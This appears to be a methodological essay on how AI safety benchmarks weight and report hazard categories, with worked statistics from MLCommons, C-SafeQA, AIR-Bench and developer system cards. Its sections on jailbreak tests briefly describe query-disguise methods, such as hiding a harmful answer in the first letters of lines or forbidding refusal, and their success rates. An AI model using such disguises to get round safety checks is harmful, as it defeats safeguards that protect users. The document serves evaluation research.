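The usual reply is that prompt shares are weights too. If the trial version of the MLCommons benchmark is left unweighted, hate gets 63.2% of the total because a program inserted the names of groups into prompts. A committee is unlikely to propose a weight that arbitrary. The threshold for a violation also sets weights, since everything below it counts as 0 and everything else as 1. Using one judge's harm scores from 1 to 5, Wan and colleagues found an attack success rate of 4.6% when they counted scores of 3 or more as successes, and 1.3% when they counted only 5s.

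Every total has weights, but that doesn't show that stated weights are better than equal ones. A committee can choose badly, and a developer can choose weights that favour its own model. But if the weights are stated, critics can see them and test how much the results depend on them.

One such test comes from *CAPE* (2026), a system for ranking software vulnerabilities. It multiplies one weight at a time by 0.5 or 1.5, rescales the others and compares the new ranking with the original. Across 30 cases, the median agreement was at least 0.93 for every weight, where 1 means an identical ranking. But halving either of two weights pushed the agreement below 0.90 in more than a third of cases, and *CAPE* concludes that these two deserve the most care.

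Suppose model A leads model B when the stated weights are 90% for hate and 10% for weapons. Raising the weight of weapons to 15% changes the totals to 4.70% for A and 4.55% for B, which puts B ahead. A's original lead therefore depends too much on the exact weights to support a claim that A is safer.

Another approach is to vary all the weights at once. *Assessing Socio-Cyber Vulnerability Using Survey and Social Media Data* (2026) recalculates an index of people's vulnerability to online scams 10,000 times with random weights that add up to 1. The result depends on the range of weights allowed. A would beat B in 14% of draws if the weight of hate could be anything from 0 to 100%, but in 62% if it had to be between 80% and 95%. Neither figure is the probability that A is safer.

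Two models can be compared without random draws because the gap between their totals is a weighted average of their gaps on each hazard, so its largest and smallest values lie at the edges of the permitted range. To find the worst case for A, a tester gives every hazard its minimum weight, then distributes the remaining weight starting with the hazard where A does worst relative to B, raising each hazard to its maximum before moving to the next. If A still has the lower total, it has the lower total under every permitted set of weights. Otherwise, the tester can report the weights at which the lead changes, as with the 85.7% for hate, and readers can judge which side of that threshold their own weights fall on.

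## The case for reporting each hazard separately

Readers need a violation rate for every hazard to apply their own weights. This is the main reason to treat the table of category rates as the result of a safety test, and any total as secondary. Readers can calculate a total from the table, but they can't recover the table from a total. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 prompts for each of twelve hazards, and a model breaks the rules on 240 of the 12,000 prompts. Its pooled rate is 2% whether it failed 20 times on every hazard or 240 times on a single one, but in the second case its rate on that hazard is 24%.

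### What the table should contain

A usable table gives the number of prompts sent, responses scored, and violations for each hazard, along with the violation rate and its 95% interval. If the table includes a total, it also gives each hazard's weight in that total.

The first two numbers differ when a filter blocks some prompts or the tester discards unusable answers, and either can change each hazard's share. Violation counts let readers combine categories without rounding errors like those in the MLCommons trial version.

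The table should also say what counted as a violation, since the rule can vary by hazard. In the MLCommons jailbreak test, Maple and colleagues score each response on two scales from 0 to 2, one for how far it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable and one for how much practical help it gives. For nine of the eleven hazards, a 2 on either scale is a violation. For privacy and sexual content, only the second scale applies, so a violation rate of 18% on privacy isn't quite comparable to 18% on hate.

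### The jailbreak test, hazard by hazard

Before any attack, eight models each answered 24 prompts per hazard, giving 192 baseline responses per hazard. Maple and colleagues publish the violation rates without counts or intervals, but each baseline rate matches a whole number of violations out of 192. The table below adds those counts and the intervals calculated from them.

| Hazard | Violations in 192 responses | Baseline rate | 95% interval | Rate under attack |
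|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 3 | 1.56% | 0.5–4.5% | 16.67% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 7 | 3.65% | 1.8–7.3% | 17.85% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 10 | 5.21% | 2.9–9.3% | 14.78% |
| Sex-related crimes | 14 | 7.29% | 4.4–11.9% | 16.87% |
| Non-violent crimes | 17 | 8.85% | 5.6–13.7% | 20.45% |
| Defamation | 22 | 11.46% | 7.7–16.7% | 19.74% |
| Intellectual property | 27 | 14.06% | 9.8–19.7% | 22.66% |
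| Suicide and self-harm | 27 | 14.06% | 9.8–19.7% | 16.05% |
| Hate | 34 | 17.71% | 13.0–23.7% | 21.79% |
| Privacy | 34 | 17.71% | 13.0–23.7% | 20.60% |
| Sexual content | 39 | 20.31% | 15.2–26.6% | 17.67% |

The overall rate rose by 7.57 points under attack, but hardly any hazard changed by that amount. The rate for violent crimes increased more than tenfold and the rate for weapons almost fivefold. Sexual content was the only hazard to improve, going from the worst of the eleven to seventh. The overall figure does not show that the models worsened most on the hazards they had handled best.

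The improvement on sexual content may be chance, because 17.67% lies well inside the baseline interval. The same is true of the small rises on suicide, hate and privacy. On the other seven hazards, the rate under attack is above the baseline interval. These intervals are rough because they treat the 192 responses as independent, although the eight models answered the same 24 prompts.

The number of responses scored under attack is also missing. With eight models, 24 prompts and eleven attacks, each hazard should have 2,112 responses, but five of the eleven published rates don't correspond to a whole number of responses out of 2,112. Some responses may have dropped out, and a reader can't tell how many or from which hazards.

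Intervals also leave out errors that more responses would not fix, such as those from the choice of prompts. Maple and colleagues tried candidate prompts on 12 models and kept the prompts that drew an unsafe response from at least two. They then took the 75 with the most safe responses for each hazard and had two reviewers pick 24. The rates therefore describe prompts that most models handle safely and a few do not. Maple and colleagues warn that the prompts are not a random sample of each hazard.

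The automated judge is another source of error. Compared with human labels on a separate set of responses, it missed 16.4% of the violations and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the acceptable responses. These error rates can't hold for the benchmark as a whole, because they would produce a reported violation rate of at least 37.9% for every hazard, even for a model that never broke a rule, and the highest rate in the table is 22.66%. The judge must wrongly flag a smaller share of the acceptable responses in the benchmark itself, but outsiders can't tell how much smaller, or whether the share differs by hazard.

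The table averages results over eight models. The unsafe rate rose by about 21 points on average for the three smaller models, which implies an average change close to zero for the five larger ones. A separate table for each model would show this difference, but each baseline rate would be based on only 24 responses.

### Dominance as a rule for ranking

A category table can support a ranking without any weights. Model A dominates model B if it does at least as well on every hazard and better on at least one, and in that case no weights can put B ahead. If A does worse on even one hazard, some weights will put B ahead. A tester can therefore say that A did better on the benchmark, whatever the weights, if and only if A dominates B.

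When neither model dominates, the honest approach is to report which model is better on each hazard. For the two models in the earlier example, that means reporting that A is three points better on hate and B is 18 points better on weapons, without naming a winner. Checking for dominance doesn't require a common scale across hazards, because it compares the models on one hazard at a time, so it still works when privacy and hate have different rules for what counts as a violation.

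Noise makes strict dominance hard to observe. Suppose A is truly safer on all twelve hazards of a benchmark, and its lead on each is large enough to show up in 90% of tests. If the results are independent across hazards, A will lead on all twelve in only 28% of tests (0.9¹²).

A tester can allow for this with a margin. If A is at most half a point worse than B on every hazard, its total is also at most half a point worse, whatever the weights. The margin is a judgement about how much harm is tolerable, so the tester should set it before seeing the results. It can be smaller for weapons than for defamation.

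### Small categories are noisy

The most serious practical objection is that category rates can be too uncertain to use. The textbook interval, the rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails just where safety testers need it, because it has no width at all when there are no violations. Wilson's interval avoids this. For a rate r measured on n prompts, with z = 1.96, its limits are

[r + z²/2n ± z × √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

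*SORRY-Bench* has ten prompts per category and *AILuminate* has 1,000 per hazard. The intervals show how different these are.

| Violations | Measured rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0–27.8% |
| 1 of 10 | 10% | 1.8–40.4% |
| 0 of 1,000 | 0% | 0–0.38% |
| 1 of 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.02–0.56% |
| 100 of 1,000 | 10% | 8.3–12.0% |

A clean record on ten prompts is compatible with a true violation rate above one in four.

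Small prompt counts also make it hard to compare models. When two models answer the same ten prompts, only the prompts on which they differ help show which is safer. Suppose model A breaks no rules and model B breaks them on five prompts. If each difference were equally likely to favor either model, all five would favor the same one with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25%. So even a gap of 50 percentage points is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. B would have to break the rules on a sixth prompt for the difference to be significant.

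However, leaving out the table only hides this uncertainty, because readers then see just the more stable total. The counts should appear next to the rates so that a reader who sees "0 of 10" knows how little evidence there is about that hazard. The remedy is to use more prompts. With no violations, it takes 381 prompts to bring the upper limit below 1%.

### Partial pooling

Statisticians have a compromise between treating each category alone and merging them all. Partial pooling estimates each category's rate partly from its own responses and partly from the overall mean, and relies more on the mean when the category is small. In the simplest version, a category with v violations in n prompts gets the estimate

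(v + m × μ) / (n + m)

where μ is the mean rate over the categories and m is the number of prompts' worth of evidence that the mean supplies. With m at zero, every category keeps its own rate, and as m grows, all the estimates approach the mean.

The data determine m. If the true rates vary between categories with mean μ and standard deviation τ, then m is μ(1 − μ)/τ² − 1, so the mean counts for more when the categories have similar rates. In the jailbreak test, the baseline rates average 11.1%, and τ is about 5.8 percentage points after subtracting the variation due to sampling, so m is about 28. With this value, the estimate for violent crimes rises from 1.6% to 2.8%, and the estimate for sexual content falls from 20.3% to 19.1%.

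Estimates for small categories move much further. With the same μ and m, no violations in ten prompts gives an estimate of 8%, which is more believable than zero. On average over many categories, such estimates are closer to the true rates than the raw rates are.

In safety testing, partial pooling can dangerously hide a real outlier. Suppose a developer has trained its model carefully on every hazard but one, and the model breaks the rules on five of the ten prompts for that hazard. Partial pooling lowers the estimated violation rate from 50% to 21%, which is below the category's own interval (24% to 76%). The method assumes that the hazards resemble one another, but the overlooked hazard differs from the rest. With 500 violations in 1,000 prompts, the estimate would be 49%, so the problem is confined to categories with little data. A tester who uses partial pooling should print the raw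 counts beside the adjusted rates, and should write more prompts for any category where the raw and adjusted rates are far apart.

The formula is a simple case of Bayesian estimation, which combines data with a prior expectation. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which describes evalstats, a statistics tool for AI evaluation, acknowledges that Bayesian methods offer more principled inference from small samples. Evalstats uses conventional intervals, and the paper leaves a Bayesian version to future work.

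### Many categories invite chance findings

Suppose two models are equally safe, and a tester compares them on each hazard with a test that has a 5% chance of finding a difference where there is none. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one such false alarm is 46% with 12 hazards and 90% with 44. Someone who searches a long table for a hazard where a rival looks worse will usually find one.

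The standard correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, which makes it 0.42% for 12 hazards and 0.11% for 44. This works badly with small categories. Even if one model broke the rules on all ten prompts in a category and the other on none, the test used above would give a p-value of 0.2%, which is still above the 0.11% threshold for 44 categories.

It is better to name in advance the few hazards that will decide the comparison, and to check surprising results on other hazards with new prompts before treating them as findings. The apparent improvement on sexual content in the jailbreak test needs this kind of check.

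### Buyers and regulators want one answer

A buyer has to choose one model, and a regulator has to approve or refuse a system, but they may not know how to read a table with twelve rates and twelve intervals. Better statistics may not help much, since *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* leaves open whether people would ignore uncertainty even when the figures are well calibrated.

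The table can still include a total, and AILuminate gives an overall grade as well as one for each hazard. But a decision doesn't always need a total. A company that runs a chatbot for teenagers could reject any model unless its upper limit is below 1% for self-harm and below 5% for defamation. A good result on defamation then can't make up for a bad one on self-harm. Choosing these thresholds still requires judgements about harm, and if there are many, a decent model will sometimes fail one by bad luck. But the company can defend each threshold separately, which is easier than defending a set of weights.

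### What developers publish

AI companies only partly follow this practice in their system cards, which they release with new models to describe their safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results by safety category and compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It gives 95% intervals for one set of jailbreak tests, on biological, violent and cyber risks. According to the card, the main tests consist of difficult cases drawn from real use, but it doesn't give the number of cases in each category.

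Some of the card's claims are that one model matches or beats another in every category. In tests of behaviour towards users under 18, Astra did better than Sol in all six categories. OpenAI also says Astra was "on par with or better than" Sol in every safety evaluation, even though Astra scored lower on hate in the tests with images. OpenAI describes that difference as not statistically significant, but this is less reassuring if the test had few prompts, because even a large decline can fail to reach significance in a small test.

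Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 shows that neither this model nor Claude Opus 5 did better on every hazard. In long conversations, Claude Opus 5.5 did better on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations. The summary describes the two models as broadly comparable on the standard safety tests, but it also lists the areas where each did better, which readers need to know.

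The fullest results by category in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 also concern long conversations. Charts show a score for each risk area, and Anthropic warns against comparing scores across areas because each has its own grading rubric. A new test on influence operations has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each, but the section gives no such count for the other areas.

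Child safety has its own tables with margins of error, which show how much one hazard can differ from the total. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.90% of single harmful requests about child safety, compared with 94.67% across all policy areas. It behaved appropriately from start to finish in 84% (±6 percentage points) of long conversations about child safety.

For single requests in general, the card gives only an overall rate across 16 policy areas and seven languages. Fable 5.1 scores 94.67%, 1.67 points below Opus 5. Anthropic attributes most of the shortfall to requests about illegal substances, often because the model declined the request but then gave related practical detail meant to reduce harm. With the system prompt of Anthropic's chat product, Fable 5.1 scores higher than Opus 5, by 99.53% to 98.54%.

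This doesn't show how much worse the model became on illegal substances. If all 16 areas had the same number of prompts, the harmless rate on illegal substances must have fallen by more than 13 points to account for over half of the gap. If illegal substances made up a quarter of the prompts, a fall of just over three points would be enough.

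## How much the weights change scores and rankings

A category's share of the prompts determines how much a change in its violation rate affects the pooled total. Its effect on the ranking also depends on how much the models differ in that category, so a small category can decide the ranking when models have similar violation rates in the larger ones.

### Weight and influence

Suppose three models answer the same 1,000 prompts, with violations in brackets:

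| | Hate (800 prompts) | Fraud (150 prompts) | Weapons (50 prompts) | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% (40) | 4% (6) | 30% (15) | 6.1% |
| Model B | 5% (40) | 6% (9) | 20% (10) | 5.9% |
| Model C | 5% (40) | 8% (12) | 4% (2) | 5.4% |

Hate has 80% of the weight but doesn't affect the ranking, because it adds four points to every model's total. If all three models failed on 20% of the hate prompts instead, each total would rise by 12 points and C would still come first. The pooled ranking matches the weapons ranking and is the reverse of the fraud ranking, even though fraud has three times as many prompts as weapons.

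A rough measure of a category's influence is its weight times the gap between the highest and lowest rates. This is zero for hate, 0.6 points for fraud (0.15 × 4) and 1.3 points for weapons (0.05 × 26). A more exact measure divides up the variance of the totals. If T is a model's total, and the variance and covariance are taken across the models, then

influence of category k = wₖ × Cov(rₖ, T) / Var(T)

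These influences add up to 100%. In the example they are 0% for hate, −81% for fraud and 181% for weapons. Fraud's influence is negative because models that do better on fraud tend to rank lower overall.

Designers can fix a hazard's weight in advance but not its influence on the ranking, which depends on the models compared. If a fourth model failed on half the hate prompts, hate would have by far the most influence. Designers should not try to equalise influence, since that would give the largest weights to hazards on which the models hardly differ. A hazard with no influence on the ranking can still matter a great deal to a buyer, who may reject any model that fails on 5% of hate prompts.

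A category does little to separate models when they all do well or all do badly on it, and *AIR-Bench 2024*, which tested 22 models, has an example of each. Models refused hate speech requests more consistently than any other kind. All of them did badly on requests for advice in regulated industries such as medicine and law, where even the Claude 3 models, which had the highest refusal rates overall, refused fewer than 20%. The gap in overall refusal rates, from 89% for Claude 3 Sonnet to 15% for DBRX Instruct, must therefore come mostly from other categories.

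In the three-model example, B beats A by only two violations. Their order depends on the difference between 15 and 10 on weapons, which could easily be due to chance.

### A limit on what reweighting can do

It is possible to work out how much a change of weights could matter without recalculating every total. Let dₖ be the difference between two models' rates in category k, and suppose the weights change from wₖ to w′ₖ. The gap between the two totals then changes by

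Σₖ (w′ₖ − wₖ) × dₖ

This change cannot be larger than

½ Σₖ |w′ₖ − wₖ| × (largest dₖ − smallest dₖ)

The part before the brackets is the amount of weight that moves from some categories to others. In the MLCommons trial version, switching from prompt shares to equal weights would move 48.9 percentage points of weight, all of it away from hate. Suppose one model leads another by two points in the pooled rate, and its leads on any two hazards differ by at most four points. The switch can change the gap by at most 0.489 × 4, or 1.96 points, so the leading model stays ahead.

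The same limit explains why equal weights barely changed the headline figure in SkillSafetyBench. Its six kinds of failure already have nearly equal counts, so equalizing the weights shifts less than two percentage points of weight.

Reweighting therefore matters most when the prompt counts are very unequal and the models are strong on different hazards. If either condition is missing, reweighting almost never changes the models' order.

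### Recomputing a published result

The unequal counts in C-SafeQA, a Chinese benchmark by Yang and colleagues, come from how its queries are disguised, not from how harmful they are. The benchmark expresses each of 269 specific risks as a question and as a statement, which gives 538 plain queries. It then applies 21 methods to disguise them. Twelve methods work on both forms, so they produce 538 queries each. The other nine, which include translation and hiding the request in the first letters of lines, work only on statements, so they produce 269 each.

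The table combines the four models' results and leaves out the 465 responses that the benchmark labels as disputed.

| Methods of disguise | Share of disguised queries | Weight if all 21 methods count equally | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine that need a statement | 27.3% | 42.9% | 40.6% |
| Twelve that work on both forms | 72.7% | 57.1% | 12.4% |

The pooled unsafe rate is 20.1%, and the equal-weight average over the 21 methods is 24.5%. The equal-weight figure is about a fifth higher because the most successful disguises happen to be ones that need a statement, and these count for less in the pooled rate. In one of them, the first letters of separate lines spell out a harmful answer, and 91% of responses were unsafe. Neither figure is better justified, since nobody has argued that these methods deserve equal weight or that some deserve half as much as others.

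The order of the four models seems more stable than their scores. Their unsafe rates run from 0.93% to 3.35% on the plain queries and from 11.68% to 30.05% on the disguised ones. Plain queries make up 5.7% of the set. Even if their weight were raised to 50%, they would have little influence on the order, because they could separate two models by at most 1.2 points, compared with 9.2 points for the disguised queries.

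However, dominance does not settle the order of every pair of models. The model that did worst on disguised queries must have beaten some other model on plain ones. If it had done worst on both, its overall rate would be about 28.5%, but the highest overall rate that Yang and colleagues report is 28.43%. Equal weights for plain and disguised queries would still not reverse the order of these two models. The average over the four models implies that the other model's rate on disguised queries was at most about 27%, about three points below the worst model's. Equal weighting would halve that gap to about 1.5 points, which is more than the 1.2 points that the plain queries could contribute in the other direction.

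These groups are types of query, not hazards, and changing the weights of hazards could affect the ranking differently. In ALERT, for example, whether Zephyr or Mistral ranks higher depends on how much weight hate and sexual content receive. Two examples are too few to show how often the choice of weights changes a ranking.

A proper count would check, for every pair of models on a benchmark, whether one dominates the other and, if not, whether the pooled rate and the equal-weight average rank them the same way. This requires each model's violations and prompt counts by hazard. The public C-SafeQA records give the model and label for every response, and the hazard category for the disguised queries, so anyone could do this for its six pairs of models. The leaderboard for *AIR-Bench 2024* includes all prompts, responses and grades, which would allow a count over 231 pairs. That benchmark has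 about 18 prompts for each of its 314 lowest-level categories, so the most informative comparison would probably be between the pooled rate and an average that gives its four main branches equal weight.

### HARMONY, a measure of uneven performance

Research on general ability has gone further in measuring how well a total score represents its parts. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) propose HARMONY, a measure that runs from 0 to 1. A high value is meant to show that a model's overall accuracy fairly summarizes its accuracy in each part of a benchmark.

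The calculation begins by dividing the questions into k subdomains. Let wᵢ be subdomain i's share of the questions, aᵢ the model's accuracy there, and μ its pooled accuracy. Each subdomain then receives a mass pᵢ proportional to

wᵢ × exp(−((aᵢ − μ)/b)²)

with the masses scaled to add up to 1. A subdomain's mass is large if it has many questions and the model's accuracy there is close to the pooled figure. The constant b sets how quickly the mass shrinks as the accuracy moves away from μ. It is 1.4826 times the median distance of the subdomain accuracies from their own median, with a minimum of 0.02. HARMONY is the entropy of the masses, a standard measure of how evenly something is spread, divided by its maximum:

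HARMONY = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln k

It equals 1 when all the masses are equal and approaches 0 when one subdomain has nearly all the mass.

A program creates the subdomains separately for each model, rather than taking them from a published taxonomy. It groups questions for which the model predicts similar answers and sets the number of groups, from 2 to 20, by how cleanly they separate, so two models can have different subdomains on the same benchmark. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also tried fixed groups based on the meaning of the questions and got similar values (correlation 0.90). With fixed groups, the measure needs only each group's size and score, so a safety tester could apply it to hazard categories.

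The HARMONY result would need careful reading, because it reflects both unequal prompt counts and unequal performance. If a model had the same violation rate on all seven hazards of the MLCommons trial version, its pooled rate would equal its rate on each hazard. HARMONY would still be 0.66, because 63% of the prompts are about hate. With the reference model's actual rates, HARMONY is about 0.61, so most of the shortfall from 1 comes from the prompt counts. Yet that model's pooled rate is almost identical to its equal-weight average.

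HARMONY can also be misleadingly high when subdomain accuracies differ widely. If two subdomains of equal size have accuracies of 95% and 5%, both are 45 points from the pooled accuracy of 50%. They therefore receive equal masses and HARMONY is 1, although the pooled figure describes neither subdomain. More generally, b grows with the spread of the accuracies, so doubling every gap usually leaves HARMONY unchanged. Uzunoğlu and colleagues did not design it to measure the size of the gaps, and they recommend reporting it alongside accuracy and subdomain results.

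### What happened when the benchmarks changed

Uzunoğlu and colleagues calculated HARMONY on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks for 36 models from five families: Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, Phi-3 and OLMo 2. The benchmarks cover reasoning, mathematics, general knowledge and truthfulness. None of them measures whether a model gives harmful responses. The closest is TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

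They then removed questions very similar to others, which reduces over-represented subdomains. The share removed ranged from 5% to 50% and was largest where HARMONY was low. On benchmarks that started with high HARMONY, such as BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, accuracy stayed about the same. On those that started low, accuracy often changed by a statistically significant amount, as it did on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. The pattern also appeared when they removed the same share from every benchmark, at five levels from 10% to 50%, so heavier pruning of the less even benchmarks does not fully explain it.

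This is good evidence that a benchmark's composition can affect its scores, but it doesn't isolate the effect of weights. Removing questions changes both the accuracy within a subdomain (a rate effect) and the subdomain's share of the total (a mix effect). Subdomain accuracies often moved closer to the average after pruning, which reweighting alone could not cause. A significant change in one model's score also doesn't show that any two models swapped ranks.

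For the Qwen3 models, average HARMONY was 0.85 in university-level biology and 0.75 in university-level physics. In biology, the models ranked the same in every subdomain as they did overall, with one exception. In physics, the 14-billion-parameter model scored higher than the 4-billion-parameter model overall (69.6% to 58.8%) but lower on special relativity (57.1% to 71.4%) and electromagnetism (66.7% to 83.3%).

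The physics result may be weaker than it looks. The percentages match 4 versus 5 correct answers out of 7 on special relativity, and 4 versus 5 out of 6 on electromagnetism. If the subdomains are that small, the larger model trails by only one question in each. A count of how many pairs dominance settles would have the same problem in small hazard categories, and would tend to overstate how often rankings depend on the weights.

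### Harder prompts are a separate problem

A hazard can also have a high violation rate because its prompts are harder to handle safely, and changing the weights does not correct this. For example, C-SafeQA's plain and disguised queries are based on the same 269 risks, but the four models gave unsafe responses to 1.8% of the plain queries and 20.1% of the disguised ones. The rate for disguised queries ranged from 6% when the prompt forbade the model to refuse to 91% for the hidden answers.

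As with the malicious users in the MLCommons trial version, a hazard tested mostly with disguised prompts would look worse than one tested with plain prompts, even if the model handled both hazards equally well. Changing the weights would not change either hazard's rate, so the tester needs the same mix of plain and disguised prompts in each category.

Yang and colleagues warn against treating their 21 methods as a matched comparison, because some apply only to statements. The statements themselves could account for part of the high rate for those nine methods.

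Prompt difficulty is harder to balance when nobody has labelled it. One remedy is to compare a model's failure rate on each hazard with a reference system's rate on the same prompts, as AILuminate's grades do. If the reference fails on 2% of hate prompts and 20% of weapons prompts, a model that fails on 3% and 20% is worse than the reference on hate and equal to it on weapons. But this comparison also hides poor performance on any hazard that the reference handles badly for reasons other than difficult prompts.

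A scoring rule can also make a hazard look difficult. *AIR-Bench 2024* counts only refusals as successes, and its general rule gives no credit for help that comes with an ethical disclaimer. MLCommons lets a model answer requests for specialized advice if it adds a disclaimer. A model that always answers with a disclaimer could therefore fail nearly every advice prompt in *AIR-Bench 2024* but pass those in the MLCommons benchmark. Testers should decide which rule is right before they change the weight of the advice category.

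### Weighting in BenchRisk

A benchmark's builders could treat misleading weights as one risk among many. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lists 57 ways a benchmark can mislead people who rely on it and 196 possible remedies. The paper's tool, BenchRisk, gives each problem a severity between 0 and 1 and a starting likelihood of 1. A benchmark earns points for remedies that reduce the severity or the likelihood. For example, letting developers run a test as often as they like has a severity of 0.8. Restricting access cuts the likelihood by 70%, which earns 0.56 points (0.8 × 0.7).

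The entry closest to uneven categories concerns a task defined too broadly for the prompts to cover reasonably well. McGregor and colleagues scored 26 benchmarks and found that 16 had no remedy for this problem. They suggest limiting a benchmark's stated scope to what its prompts cover. This would prevent a test with no prompts on self-harm from being presented as a measure of general safety, but it wouldn't change how much each hazard counts in the total. A benchmark with a precisely stated scope could still give one of its seven hazards 63% of the weight.

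BenchRisk's scores for the two MLCommons benchmarks suggest that spreading prompts more evenly across hazards raises the comprehensiveness score only slightly. Hate fell from 63% of the prompts in the trial version to about 8% in AILuminate, but the comprehensiveness score rose only from 48 to 51 out of 100, while the correctness score rose from 34 to 77. Other changes between the versions may have offset some of the benefit of better balance, and the scores rest on expert judgement. Some of the people behind BenchRisk also worked on both MLCommons benchmarks.

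BenchRisk's own ranking averages five scores with equal weight, for comprehensiveness, intelligibility, consistency, correctness and longevity. AILuminate comes first with an average of 74, and on the published figures it scores at least as high on all five as 18 of the other 25 benchmarks. One of the seven exceptions is RealToxicityPrompts, a test for toxic text, which averages only 25 but beats AILuminate on comprehensiveness by 59 to 51. If the other four scores shared the remaining weight equally, RealToxicityPrompts would overtake AILuminate only if comprehensiveness had more than 88.7% of the total weight, which few people would defend.
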